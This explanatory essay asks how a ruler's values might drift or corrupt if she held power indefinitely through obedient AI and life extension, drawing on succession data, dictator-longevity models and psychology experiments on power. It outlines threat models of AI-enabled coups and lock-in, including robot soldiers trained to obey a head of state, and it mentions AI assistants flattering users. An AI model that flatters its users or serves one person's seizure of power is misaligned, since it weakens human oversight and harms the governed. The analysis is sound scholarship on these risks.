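# Value drift and corruption of a ruler who holds power indefinitely through AI

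## The question and its terms

In the study of advanced AI and political power, value drift in a ruler concerns what would happen to a person's values if that person controlled a society through AI, did not age, and could not lose office. Nobody has been in that position. The available evidence comes from experiments on power, records of past rulers and the behaviour of present-day chatbots, each of which only partly resembles the case.

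Suppose a prime minister is 55 when a war breaks out, and her parliament gives her sole command of the AI systems that run the army, the tax offices and the power grid. She wants to end the war, feed everyone and hold an election within ten years. The war ends. New treatments stop her ageing, the AI systems keep order, and nobody can make her leave. At 355 she is still in charge, and the election has not taken place. Whose values govern the country now? She still signs the decrees, but she may remember very little of her life before the war and may no longer care about the things for which she took power.

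A ruler here is one person with final control over a society and over the AI systems that run and defend it. Her AI is obedient, meaning it does what its controller intends, whatever the controller's values are. It would carry out an order to starve a province as competently as an order to feed it. It may also be superintelligent, or far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work, though the case doesn't depend on it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how long AI-run institutions could last, assumes only AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Superintelligence matters more for whether the treatments arrive in time and whether the ruler could get moral advice worth having.

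### Growth, corruption and drift

At 55 the prime minister believes in long prison sentences. Over the next thirty years she reads many studies showing that long sentences make prisoners more likely to reoffend after release. She also visits prisons, and she comes to think that the state owes prisoners a second chance. Her younger self would have been surprised by this view but persuaded by the reasons for it. This is an endorsed change, meaning a change in values that the earlier self would accept as learning or growth after hearing the reasons.

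She handles the election differently, postponing it at 65 because of a bad harvest and at 80 because she thinks the opposition is unfit to govern. By 120 she has stopped giving reasons. She sees petitions for a vote as ingratitude and can't imagine the country without her in charge. This is corruption, which here means value drift that comes from holding power and moves a ruler towards self-interest, self-importance or indifference to others.

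Value drift is a wider term than corruption. It covers any change in what a person cares about that their earlier self would not endorse, even if fully informed. The prime minister went into politics to help the fishing towns where she grew up. By the time she is 250, everyone she knew there has been dead for 150 years, her passion is astronomy, and she lets engineers have the coast for a launch site without regret. Her younger self would have been appalled, even knowing all the facts. But power need not have caused the change, since anyone who lived that long might lose such an attachment.

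These definitions make the ruler at 55 the judge of herself at 355, and a philosopher might ask what justifies this. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) discusses a relevant case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates and means to give them to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that gives the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that the man who asks will be only "his corrupted later self". This is self-binding, which means acting now to restrict what one's later self can choose.

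Parfit thought the wife was right to refuse. He held that overlapping chains of memory, character and intention make someone the same person over time, and that these connections weaken as years pass. The middle-aged landowner is in effect a new self, who can't release her from a promise she made to the old one. Beck replied that if the landowner is a new self, the young man had no right to give away the new self's land. Beck also argued that the landowner keeps some of his say, because he loses his socialism but not all his memories, traits and projects.

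The problem is much more serious after three centuries than after twenty years. On the standard psychological theory, the ruler at age 355 is still the same person, because her self at 355 is connected to her self at 300, that self to the one at 250, and so on back, even if nothing links the first and last directly. The American philosopher David Lewis disagreed. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), he accepted that a body that outlived its psychological connections would come to house a different person. If Lewis is right, the country has changed rulers without anyone noticing. The definitions of drift and corruption do not depend on which view is right. They use the earlier self's values as the standard for the practical reason that people were offered those values when they gave her control.

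### Why the changes are hard to tell apart

If a ruler cancels an election by decree, her subjects cannot tell why from the decree alone. She may have come to love power, she may have learned of a real danger without any change in her values, or she may never have cared about elections.

Observers' own values also affect how they judge a change in someone. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they themselves consider good than in behaviour they consider bad. Heiphetz et al. (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which adults thought a character's identity had changed more when the character became worse than when they became better. So citizens who like the new sentencing law will tend to say that the ruler has found herself, while those who hate it will tend to say that power has made her a different person. These studies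 tested how people judge others from short descriptions. They give reason to think that popular opinion is an unreliable way to tell growth from corruption, but not that the two are the same thing.

The ruler herself may be no better at judging whether her values have drifted. She assesses her present values by those same values, so they will seem right to her at 120, just as they did at 55. Power may also distort her judgment. In the three studies of *Power shapes power construal*, people placed in a powerful condition tended to think of power as something that serves others, and a heightened sense of entitlement statistically accounted for the tendency. The paper calls this a "prosocial gloss" because other experiments report plenty of selfish behaviour by people with power. Holding a brief role in an experiment is very different from ruling for centuries, but if the finding holds for rulers,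 a ruler's sincere belief that she serves her people is weak evidence that she does.

How a change came about is probably a better guide than how it feels to the ruler afterwards. It matters whether she heard the reasons on both sides, whether she could have stopped or turned back, and whether anyone who stood to gain was steering her.

### Three limits on past rulers

Every ruler so far has died, has had to leave power to somebody else, and has needed other people in order to rule.

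For a ruler to avoid death indefinitely, doctors would have to halt or reverse ageing and cure the diseases that kill at any age, which no existing treatment can do. Guards would also have to prevent murder and accident. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. A 55-year-old ruler could then live to benefit from many medical advances. However, human drug trials are among the things that extra thinking speeds up least.

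Succession brings in new views because heirs and party colleagues never want exactly what the last ruler wanted. A ruler who neither dies nor grows senile needs no heir, so medicine that prevents both would also remove most of this limit. If she died anyway, AI systems would have to keep applying her wishes. Forethought argues that they could, because copies kept in many places do not age and no assassin could reach them all.

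Pushback means criticism, refusal or resistance by people whom the ruler cannot safely ignore. Even a dictator can't collect taxes or put down a revolt alone. Soldiers may decline to shoot, officials may delay an order and workers may strike, so the ruler has to pay these people, persuade them or at least listen to them. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), this dependence spreads power through a society. AI would end the dependence if machines that all obeyed one person could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers. Strikes would then not halt any work, and there would be no human soldiers to mutiny. The ruler could even discard the allies who helped her into power, because she would no longer need them.

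Forethought does not expect AI systems to be loyal to one person by default, and it predicts strong pressure to make them follow the law. But it sketches ways that pressure might fail. In one, a military under threat from a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

Criticism could also disappear without force. Sycophancy is the tendency of an adviser, human or artificial, to agree with and flatter the person advised. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which models how AI assistants influence their users, argues that controlling an AI requires both the ability to overrule it and the ability to notice when to do so. A flattering assistant weakens the user's ability to notice but leaves the ability to overrule intact. The model covers ordinary users,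 who at least have friends and colleagues to contradict them, whereas a ruler who holds power through AI might have nobody to do so.

Secure power is power that no rival, subject, illness or natural death threatens. A ruler freed from the three limits might still not have it, since a foreign state could invade. People disagree about whether secure power would make a ruler worse or kinder.

### What "power corrupts" can mean

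The English historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". People use the phrase to make three different claims, only one of which is about values changing.

One claim is that power attracts bad people. The political scientist Brian Klaas defends it in *Corruptible* with an experiment in which students rolled a die 42 times, reported their own scores and earned more for every six. Students who wanted to join the civil service were more likely than others to lie in India, where the service is corrupt, and less likely to lie in Denmark, where it is clean.

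Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, tried to separate the traits of people who gain power from the effects of having it. In one of their five studies, 179 employees threw a virtual die five times and reported the total. They needed 14 to qualify for a well-paid extra task, but the researchers had rigged the die to give a total of 12. Sixty-three people claimed 14 or more. Those in senior jobs cheated more often, but the link with seniority was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for dominance (a forceful, domineering manner, measured by questionnaire). This gives the attraction claim some support, but the coefficient for seniority fell only from 0.36 to 0.30, which leaves room for an effect of power itself. Holding a senior job may also make people more domineering.

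Another claim is that power reveals what people already were. Kim and Guinote cite work in which students who kept a careful account of what others owed them used power selfishly, while students inclined to help others did not. Suppose the prime minister always despised her critics but was polite to them because she needed their votes. At 70 she no longer needs votes, and she jails her critics. This is not drift, because her values have not changed, though it looks the same to outsiders. A device that held her to the values she had at 55 would not protect the critics, because those values already included contempt for them.

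Only the remaining claim, that power changes people, describes drift. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review that draws on neuroscience, psychology and sociology, treats power as a corrupting force. Klaas is more doubtful. Leading Blog's *Corruptible* (2022) quotes him as calling the usual opinion of how much power corrupts "overly cynical". It may be impossible to tell whether power corrupted any particular ruler. Blaug, in *How Power Corrupts*, asks whether it corrupted Hitler or whether he had been mad all along.

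Experiments avoid this problem by assigning power at random, so that the powerful and the powerless start out alike. But as a writer in The Psychologist notes, they show what power does to people who neither particularly wanted it nor trained for it. Someone who ends up in sole control of a country's AI will very likely have wanted power.

### Lock-in, and stable values that are not good ones

Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions control the future and can no longer be displaced. Forethought defines value lock-in more exactly. Before a certain time, powerful actors might come to hold any of many different values. After that time, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt a value from outside it.

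Rule by one person fits this definition awkwardly. Forethought points out that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. No army or election can alter the prime minister's state, but all of it can change if she changes. Her position is locked in, but the values it serves are only as stable as her mind over three hundred years. To lock in the values too, she would have to stop herself from changing or hand control to something that does not change.

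It is far from obvious that a ruler's values should stay the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that value lock-in is dangerous because it can make harmful or outdated values permanent. But some stability is desirable. Forethought gives basic human rights as an example of something people might want to make last. A ruler can keep or lose either good or bad values.

Imagine a kindly ruler who took power at 55 in 1726 and was still ruling in 2026. If his values had never changed, he might still think slavery natural and votes for women absurd. If he had learned and reflected, he might have given up both opinions for reasons his younger self would have accepted. But an endorsed change can also make a ruler worse, since a cruel man may grow more thorough in his cruelty with his younger self's full approval. Drift, meanwhile, can improve a ruler's values. If the kindly ruler turned against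 slavery only because his courtiers did, and his younger self would have rejected every argument for doing so, the change would be value drift by the definition above, even though it freed the people he had enslaved.

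## How death and succession limit rulers

When a dictator dies, a successor with different opinions may take over. In a chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that this is the main reason the Soviet Union and China became less brutal. If he is right, a totalitarian state whose ruler never died would be less likely to change in this way.

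### Stalin, Mao and their successors

Stalin and Mao both held power until they died, and neither faced a serious threat from inside his country. After Stalin died in 1953, several leading Communists fought for his position and Nikita Khrushchev won. He kept the basic structure of the Soviet state, but he killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinists publish. Colleagues who disliked this openness later removed him, though they did not bring back mass murder. As the leadership aged, the party struggled to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead it, and in 1985 it chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms grew into larger changes, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China changed faster after Mao died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping soon won the struggle to succeed him, returned farming to private hands in all but name and let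 people live fairly normal lives.

Caplan denies that communism's economic failure would have forced any leader to reform. Stalin and Mao were at their most secure while millions of their subjects starved, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. The new leaders could have carried on as before, but they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

Caplan thinks they felt differently mainly because they could look abroad. People in freer countries were obviously richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this. A totalitarian state could cut off contact, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind and no better example for its officials to see. Caplan gave a 5% chance that such a government will arise in the next thousand years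 and last at least another thousand. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and cut it to 0.1% if the number does not fall. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork.

The historical argument also rests on very few cases. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the conventional account of how Khrushchev and Deng won power, but agrees that both successions brought in more reform-minded leaders.

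Caplan attributes the reforms to new leaders rather than to old ones changing their minds. Khrushchev had served under Stalin for decades, as Deng had under Mao, and neither could do much to act on his own opinions until his predecessor died. Caplan thinks that if medicine had kept Stalin and Mao "in peak condition forever", they would probably still be in power. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), he wrote that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". Life extension is one such technology, and he also discusses brain scans that could expose secret doubters before they rose through the party.

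### What usually happens when a dictator dies

Most dictators' deaths change much less than Stalin's or Mao's did. Islam Karimov had led Uzbekistan for 25 years when he died in September 2016. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but power passed smoothly to the prime minister and the political system carried on.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) argue in *When Dictators Die* that regimes usually survive a dictator's natural death in office. Their main figures, given in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, cover all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the same group was still in power under the same rules a year later, and in 76% it was after five years. When autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43% of regimes lasted a year and 32% lasted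 five. Even when a death did bring down the regime, a new dictatorship followed 70% of the time.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the generals, ministers and party officials a dying dictator leaves behind, who chose to support him instead of challenging him. They owe their privileges to the system, and a fight over the succession could destroy it, so they have good reason to unite behind a new leader. They are less likely to succeed where one man's power has replaced strong institutions. Highly personalised dictatorships collapsed after 22% of leaders' deaths, compared with 6% for dictatorships that had a strong party or a politically active military.

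These results contradict Caplan less than they seem to, because a regime can survive while its ruler's values change a great deal. The Communist Party was still in power in the Soviet Union five years after Stalin died, and in China five years after Mao died, so both deaths would count as continuity here. But the release of Stalin's slave labourers after his death mattered enormously to the people released.

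The comparison with other exits also can't show what would have happened if the dictator had lived. Coups and revolts happen mostly in countries where the regime is already in trouble, which probably explains much of the gap between 87% and 43%. A better way to measure the effect of a dictator's death would be to compare the same country just before and just after it.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether leaders affect economic growth. A bad economy can drive a leader from office, so growth may shift around a change of leader even if the new leader didn't cause the shift. To avoid this problem, they studied only leaders who died in office of illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is close to random. They had suitable data for 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before and after, leaving out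 the year of the death, and tested whether the difference was unusually large for that country.

Economic growth changed after autocrats died in office. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, although there were few of them in the data. By one estimate, replacing an average autocrat with one who was better for growth than about five in six others would raise growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest where the autocrat had ruled without political parties or a legislature. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

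Economic growth was about as likely to fall after a death as to rise, and the average change across all 57 cases was almost exactly zero. So a dictator's death gives a country the chance of a better ruler but doesn't reliably bring one. That chance benefits a country with a terrible ruler, but a country with an unusually good one will probably end up worse off. Jones and Olken also tested whether growth improved more after the deaths of longer-serving leaders, as one might expect if power steadily corrupted them, and found that it did not. But growth is a poor measure of a ruler's values, because a cruel ruler can run a growing economy.

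Violent deaths may have different effects from natural ones. Jones and Olken later studied assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004. Jones said that successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to "sustained moves toward democracy" (Kellogg School of Management, 2008). An assassin could still kill a ruler who did not age, but obedient AI guards would make that ruler much harder to reach.

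### How much longer dictators would rule without ageing

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he made the estimate, thinks that Caplan worries too much about ageless dictators. He described his work in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). Sandberg fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for estimating how factors such as age change the chance of an event at a given moment, to databases of political leaders losing power. He then used the model to estimate that authoritarian leaders who did not age would rule for about four years longer than the average of roughly 12.

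Not ageing would add little to most dictators' time in power, because few stay in office long enough for ageing to matter. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of his competitors, stays fairly low for a while and then slowly rises, partly because he ages. Sandberg says that most dictators fall to the "other scary people they surround themselves with". According to the same interview, Caplan puts the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%.

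In 2023, Forethought still described Sandberg's results as forthcoming, and they don't seem to have been published since. Without a published version, outsiders can't check which leaders he included or how much the four-year figure depends on his assumptions.

The two men are partly answering different questions. Sandberg gives an average for all dictators, including the many who fall within a few years, whereas Stalin had survived the dangerous early period and killed his rivals. Personalist leaders are those whose power rests on themselves and not on a party or an army. A researcher told the Russian news outlet Meduza (2023) that once such leaders have ruled for about 20 years, they leave office mainly by dying. An end to ageing could extend these leaders' rule by far more than four years.

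Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dictator faces a constant 10% risk of being overthrown and a constant 3% risk of dying each year. When a yearly risk is constant, the average number of years until the event is one divided by the risk, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. The two risks add up to 13%, so the dictator rules for an average of 1/0.13, or about 7.7 years.

| What can still end the rule | Yearly risk | Average length of rule |
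|---|---|---|
| Overthrow or death | 13% | 7.7 years |
| Overthrow only | 10% | 10 years |
| Death only | 3% | 33 years |
| Rare accidents only | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

Curing ageing would mainly benefit rulers whose rivals can no longer overthrow them. It would lengthen such a dictator's average rule from 33 years to 1,000, assuming that one ruler in a thousand dies in an accident each year. If rivals can still overthrow the dictator, it would add only 2.3 years.

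Sandberg's figures lead to a similar result. An average rule of 12 years implies a 1/12 yearly risk of losing power, and an average of 16 years without ageing implies a risk of 1/16. The difference, 1/48, is the risk from ageing. If ageing were the only way to lose power, the average rule would last 48 years. This estimate is rough, because Sandberg's model lets the risks change over time, but it suggests that overthrow ends dictators' rule about three times as often as ageing does.

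Averages can also hide a few very long reigns. Suppose that 99 out of 100 ageless dictators face a 10% yearly risk of overthrow, while the last has obedient AI and faces only a 0.1% yearly risk of a fatal accident. Half of the hundred would lose power within about seven years. The one secure ruler would raise the group's average reign from 10 years to about 20, and could expect to outlast nearly all the others by centuries. Records of past dictators include nobody like this, so analyzing those records could not reveal such a ruler.

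Agelessness might even shorten an ordinary dictator's rule. A deputy who expects to outlive an old dictator has a reason to wait, but would lose it if the dictator stopped ageing. Sandberg mentions that the people around a dictator may get fed up with waiting. If they rebelled sooner, agelessness would add less than four years to an ordinary dictator's rule.

Obedient AI could remove this danger too, because the ruler would no longer depend on deputies who could turn on her. Forethought adds that a rebellion by everyone else would fail if the state were powerful enough compared with its population. Sandberg's estimate therefore holds only while overthrow remains possible. The bottom row of the table fits the prime minister at 355 better, unless a foreign state defeats her.

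### Dictators are already getting older

The political scientist Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. The average for democratic leaders has stayed at around 55, which he attributes to the regular turnover under democratic institutions. He tests three explanations for the dictators' rising age, and the evidence favours two of them, that better medicine keeps dictators alive longer and that they have learned to hold on to power more effectively, over the third, that they are older when they take over. So both risks in the calculation above seem to have been falling for decades without advanced AI.

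Nyrup argues that older dictators bring lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. It is unclear whether these harms would continue under a ruler who did not age. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of ageing dictators and growth in 116 countries, models a dictator who spreads the economy's resources over the time he expects to rule. If he expects to die or lose power soon, he has less reason to leave anything for later, and growth falls. A ruler who expected to live for centuries would have the opposite incentive and might look after the economy very well, but she would have equally good reason to invest in surveillance and robot soldiers.

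### What life extension can do, and who wants it

No treatment available in late 2026 stops people from ageing. Sandberg said in 2018 that some ways of slowing ageing were starting to work well in the laboratory but would take a long time to reach patients. Friend's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) describes biohackers "at the fringes of science" who hope to add decades to human life or extend it indefinitely, and investors who hope for huge returns. Many scholars expect much less. *Science Fiction, Legal Fiction, Political Fiction, and the 100-Year Life* (Alstott, Gluck and Rusyn, 2025) discusses a prediction that most children born today in rich countries will live past 100, and calls even this "science fiction", in the sense that it depends on hypothetical advances. These forecasts are about whole populations, though, and a ruler would need the treatments to work for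 only one person.

Some rulers have shown interest in living much longer. According to Wiblin and Harris, Stalin had a life-extension programme meant to make him immortal. In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin telling Xi Jinping that people might be able to keep replacing their organs, grow younger and perhaps become immortal. Xi replied that people may live to 150 by the end of this century. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *The Politics of Longevity* takes the exchange more seriously than many commentators, who treated it as odd small talk, because Russia has a $26 billion state initiative behind the idea, with scientists working towards printed human organs. However, new organs would not by themselves keep a brain young.

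Caplan thinks governments should not hold back life extension for fear of immortal dictators. He writes that it would be "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk of tyranny in the distant future. He would let individuals use such technologies freely but would closely watch what governments do with them.

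## What experiments show about power and behaviour

Life extension could give a ruler centuries in power, but how power changes the person who holds it is a separate question. Psychologists have studied that question since the early 1970s, mostly by giving volunteers a little power and watching how they use it. They have good evidence that power goes with bolder and less restrained behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it makes people less kind.

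### The approach-inhibition theory

Most of this research draws on a theory from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). They define power as one person's relative capacity to change how others fare by giving or withholding resources or by inflicting punishment. They distinguish power from status, the respect that others grant, and from authority, which comes with an office. A blackmailer, for example, can have power without status or authority.

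The theory assumes that people respond to the world in two broad ways. They go after rewards such as food, money and praise (approach), or they watch for threats and hold back (inhibition). Powerful people spend more time in approach because they have more rewards within reach and fewer people who can interfere with them. Powerless people spend more time in inhibition because they face more punishment and constraint.

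Suppose the prime minister wants to tear up a treaty that a cabinet colleague spent years negotiating. If she can lose office, she thinks about how he will react, worries about a revolt, goes over the arguments and perhaps drops the idea. If she can't lose office, the theory predicts that she will focus on what she would gain from ending the treaty and feel cheerful instead of anxious. She will trust her first impression instead of working through the question, and will act without hesitating.

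A person without restraint acts on whatever impulse she has, which may be generous, so the theory does not imply that power makes everyone cruel. Keltner and colleagues expect powerful people to behave more consistently from one situation to the next, which should make a kind person more reliably kind. But they also expect powerful people to treat others more as means to their own ends and to behave more often in socially inappropriate ways. Unlike powerless people, powerful people don't have to pay attention to what others want. So the theory gives most reason to fear neglect, and it suggests that deliberate cruelty is most likely in people who already have cruel impulses. Keltner and colleagues add that the effects may depend on how stable the power is and whether its holder has to answer to anyone.

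### How researchers make people powerful

Experimenters usually give volunteers power in one of three ways. Some volunteers spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over another person, while a comparison group writes about something ordinary. Galinsky (2003) introduced this method in *From power to action*, on the assumption that most people have felt powerful at some point. Other volunteers play a role, such as a manager who can fire workers. Others divide real money among people who have no say in how it is divided.

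Asking volunteers to write about a memory of having power is quick and inexpensive, but it creates only a feeling of power. Assigning them a role, such as manager, gives them something to decide, but they also bring their own ideas of how a manager should behave. Giving them control of money comes closest to what a ruler has, because their decisions actually make other people richer or poorer.

### Kipnis's managers

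The psychologist David Kipnis ran one of the earliest of these experiments in 1972, which MacLellan (2013) describes in an undergraduate thesis, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated company. Half of the students could raise the workers' pay, cut it or transfer workers to other jobs. The rest could only talk to the workers.

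The managers with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in 16% of them. The other managers used persuasion every time because they had no other means. This is not very surprising, since managers who can offer raises will probably use them.

In Kipnis's experiment, managers with powers rated their workers' abilities and value to the company lower than managers without powers did. The more often they tried to influence a worker, the less they thought that worker was worth. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. Kipnis also asked whether the managers would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke. About five of the 14 managers with powers said yes (35%), compared with about eleven of the 14 without (79%).

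This can happen without selfishness. A manager gives orders and money, sees the work get done, concludes that it got done because of the orders and money, and stops giving the worker credit. A ruler who governs by command could come to look down on her subjects in the same way while still meaning well. But if AI does all the work, she will have few workers to look down on, and Kipnis did not test how powerful people regard those they no longer need.

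MacLellan searched for a published replication, wrote to specialists in the field and found none, so he ran a small one with seven students, too few to settle the matter. He reported that they used their powers in only two of 28 attempts to influence workers, and he suggested that managers' habits had changed since 1972. But he counted only threats and punishments, and all four students who could offer a raise did so.

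### Leaders who could take money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran two much larger experiments for *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. For the first, they recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and picked 162 at random as leaders. The others became followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. By default, a leader got 220 points and each follower 190, and points were worth cash. A leader could give up 10 points to benefit the followers, or take an extra 50 while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 while the followers lost 180 in total, so taking extra points always left the group as a whole poorer.

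The researchers varied power by giving each leader either one or three followers and either three or four options. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader made a greedy choice.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before choosing any leaders, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% said the leader should take extra money at the followers' expense, and everyone heard this result. The researchers then made 168 students leaders, each with one follower and 15 decisions to make in three stages. They randomly picked 72 of these leaders to receive more power, which meant two extra followers in the second stage and the greediest option in the third.

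Most leaders in both groups had said beforehand that greedy choices were wrong. Of those whose power stayed low, 47% acted on that view throughout the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader who gained power would choose greedily in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25%, and then to 39%. For the other leaders it stayed at around 14%, so practice alone did not make them greedier, although 15 decisions are far too few to rule out a slower change.

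Bendahan and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of what a leader wants. In slightly altered notation, it is:

satisfaction = L + g·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Here L is the leader's starting pay, x is how far she goes in helping herself, and g is what each further step earns her. The norm, n, is the largest x that other people find acceptable. Each step beyond the norm makes her feel guilt, c, which the researchers assume falls as her power, p, rises. She stops at the norm while c is larger than g, but takes as much as she can once she has enough power that c is smaller than g.

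If this is right, power changes the leader by making her feel less guilty about the same act. But she might behave the same way without changing. Suppose a leader would give up 80 points to avoid the guilt of cheating her followers, however much she takes from them. She will turn down an extra 50 points and accept an extra 150, though her conscience is the same both times. The greediest option may have offered some leaders enough money to outweigh their guilt.

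The leader's gain stays at 50 points however many followers there are, but the loss is divided among them, from 60 points for a single follower to 20 for each of three, so leaders may have felt they were hurting each person less. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to raiding public funds, where each taxpayer loses very little. A ruler with 50 million subjects would face both temptations every day, since she could gain enormously while each subject lost almost nothing. She might govern worse than she expected to at 55 even if her values never changed.

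### Why two large reviews seem to disagree

In a meta-analysis titled *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) combined 1,712 results from 813 separate samples with 269,534 participants. They found strong support for the theory. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive emotion, more automatic thinking and less restrained behaviour. It was more strongly linked to approach than to inhibition. Emotion accounted for most of power's indirect influence on behaviour, so powerful people may act boldly largely because they feel good.

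In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 participants to test whether a momentary experience of power changes how much people help, donate and cooperate. They found no significant effect overall.

Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of behaviour. Someone who has lost some restraint might interrupt a colleague, place a risky bet or hand a beggar £20. All three fit the approach-inhibition theory, but only the last is prosocial.

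In a meta-analysis of 261 results, *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) found that power was correlated with both useful bold behaviour, such as speaking up and innovating (0.21), and harmful bold behaviour, such as dishonesty and aggression (0.19). These correlations are modest, as differences in power account for only about 4% of the differences in each kind of behaviour. The correlation with helping and altruism was −0.07, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The data include measurements of people's standing in real jobs as well as experiments, so some of the link may exist because bold people rise to powerful positions. Feeling powerful predicted behaviour much better than holding a powerful position did.

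An average near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues measured the gap between more and less powerful people in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ. When other people could see what they did, the powerful were 0.75 standard deviations more generous, a large gap. When nobody could see, they were 0.37 less generous, though chance could explain that result. Appeals that stressed the benefit to the helper worked better on powerful people, by 0.72, while appeals that stressed the benefit to others showed no clear difference between the two groups.

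This fits the approach-inhibition theory well, because praise is a reward. The prime minister might open a hospital on camera and leave a prisoner's letter unread the same afternoon. If so, her subjects could learn little from her public generosity about how she treated people out of sight.

However, these contrasts rest on few results, as only 23 of the 106 came from studies that clearly made the behaviour visible or hidden. The published data also contain some apparent errors. In around twenty rows, the effect is negative but its uncertainty range is mostly or entirely positive. The researchers may have reversed the sign of an effect without reversing its range. Until someone checks, the exact averages deserve some caution.

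### Power and existing character

If power mainly removes restraint, it should make selfish people more selfish and helpful people more helpful. The best-known evidence for this comes from Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), who compared students who keep account of what others owe them with students inclined to help. As MacLellan describes the experiment, the students divided tasks between themselves and people who were absent. The account-keepers left more work to the absent people, while the helpful students took on more themselves.

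DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found something similar for moral identity, which is how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of who they are. As Bendahan and colleagues summarise the study, people with a weak moral identity were more prone to act in their own interest when they had power.

But the Swiss experiments fit this idea badly. Leaders who scored as honest on a personality questionnaire made fewer greedy choices at the start, but their honesty did not detectably protect them when they gained power. The researchers also did not find that leaders who had behaved selfishly in an earlier game reacted more strongly to power. Choosing an honest person as ruler would probably give a country a better start, but on this evidence it would not stop power from making her worse.

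Power increased greed in leaders with low and high testosterone, but more than twice as steeply in those with high levels. Mead (2018) similarly reports that power increased the exploitative and entitled side of narcissism in people with high testosterone.

Power may also make people harder to influence. Live Science's *Power Doesn't Corrupt, Study Suggests* describes experiments in which college students who felt powerful relied more on their own views and less on other people's. One of the researchers, Joe Magee, suggested that the newly elected Barack Obama might therefore be less open to influence from his advisers. A ruler with the same tendency would be harder for advisers to mislead, but also harder for them to correct.

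Another possibility is that only one kind of power causes harm. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) reports three studies of people working in organisations in Poland and the United States. Power over others was associated with more aggression and exploitation, while personal control was associated with less of both. High office tends to bring both kinds of power, which may be why office-holders' behaviour varied so much. The prime minister would have more of each kind than anyone in history, and nobody knows which would matter more at such high levels.

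### Failed replications

Some findings about power have not held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. One pair of studies reported that people putted golf balls and threw darts far better after writing about a time when they had power, with effects of 0.71 and 0.73 standard deviations. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf study twice and tried other tests of skill. Across 603 participants, the effect was 0.09 standard deviations, which is consistent with no effect.

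Golf has little to do with morality, but the replications exposed a weakness in the method. In the first, independent readers scored the stories from 1 to 8 for how much power the writer had in them. The powerful group's stories averaged 5.4 and the comparison group's 1.3. Yet when the writers rated how much in charge they had felt, from 1 to 5, the groups averaged 3.5 and 3.3. People who described an ordinary conversation had apparently felt almost as much in charge as people who described having power over someone. In the second replication, the powerful group did report feeling more in charge, but again did not play significantly better golf.

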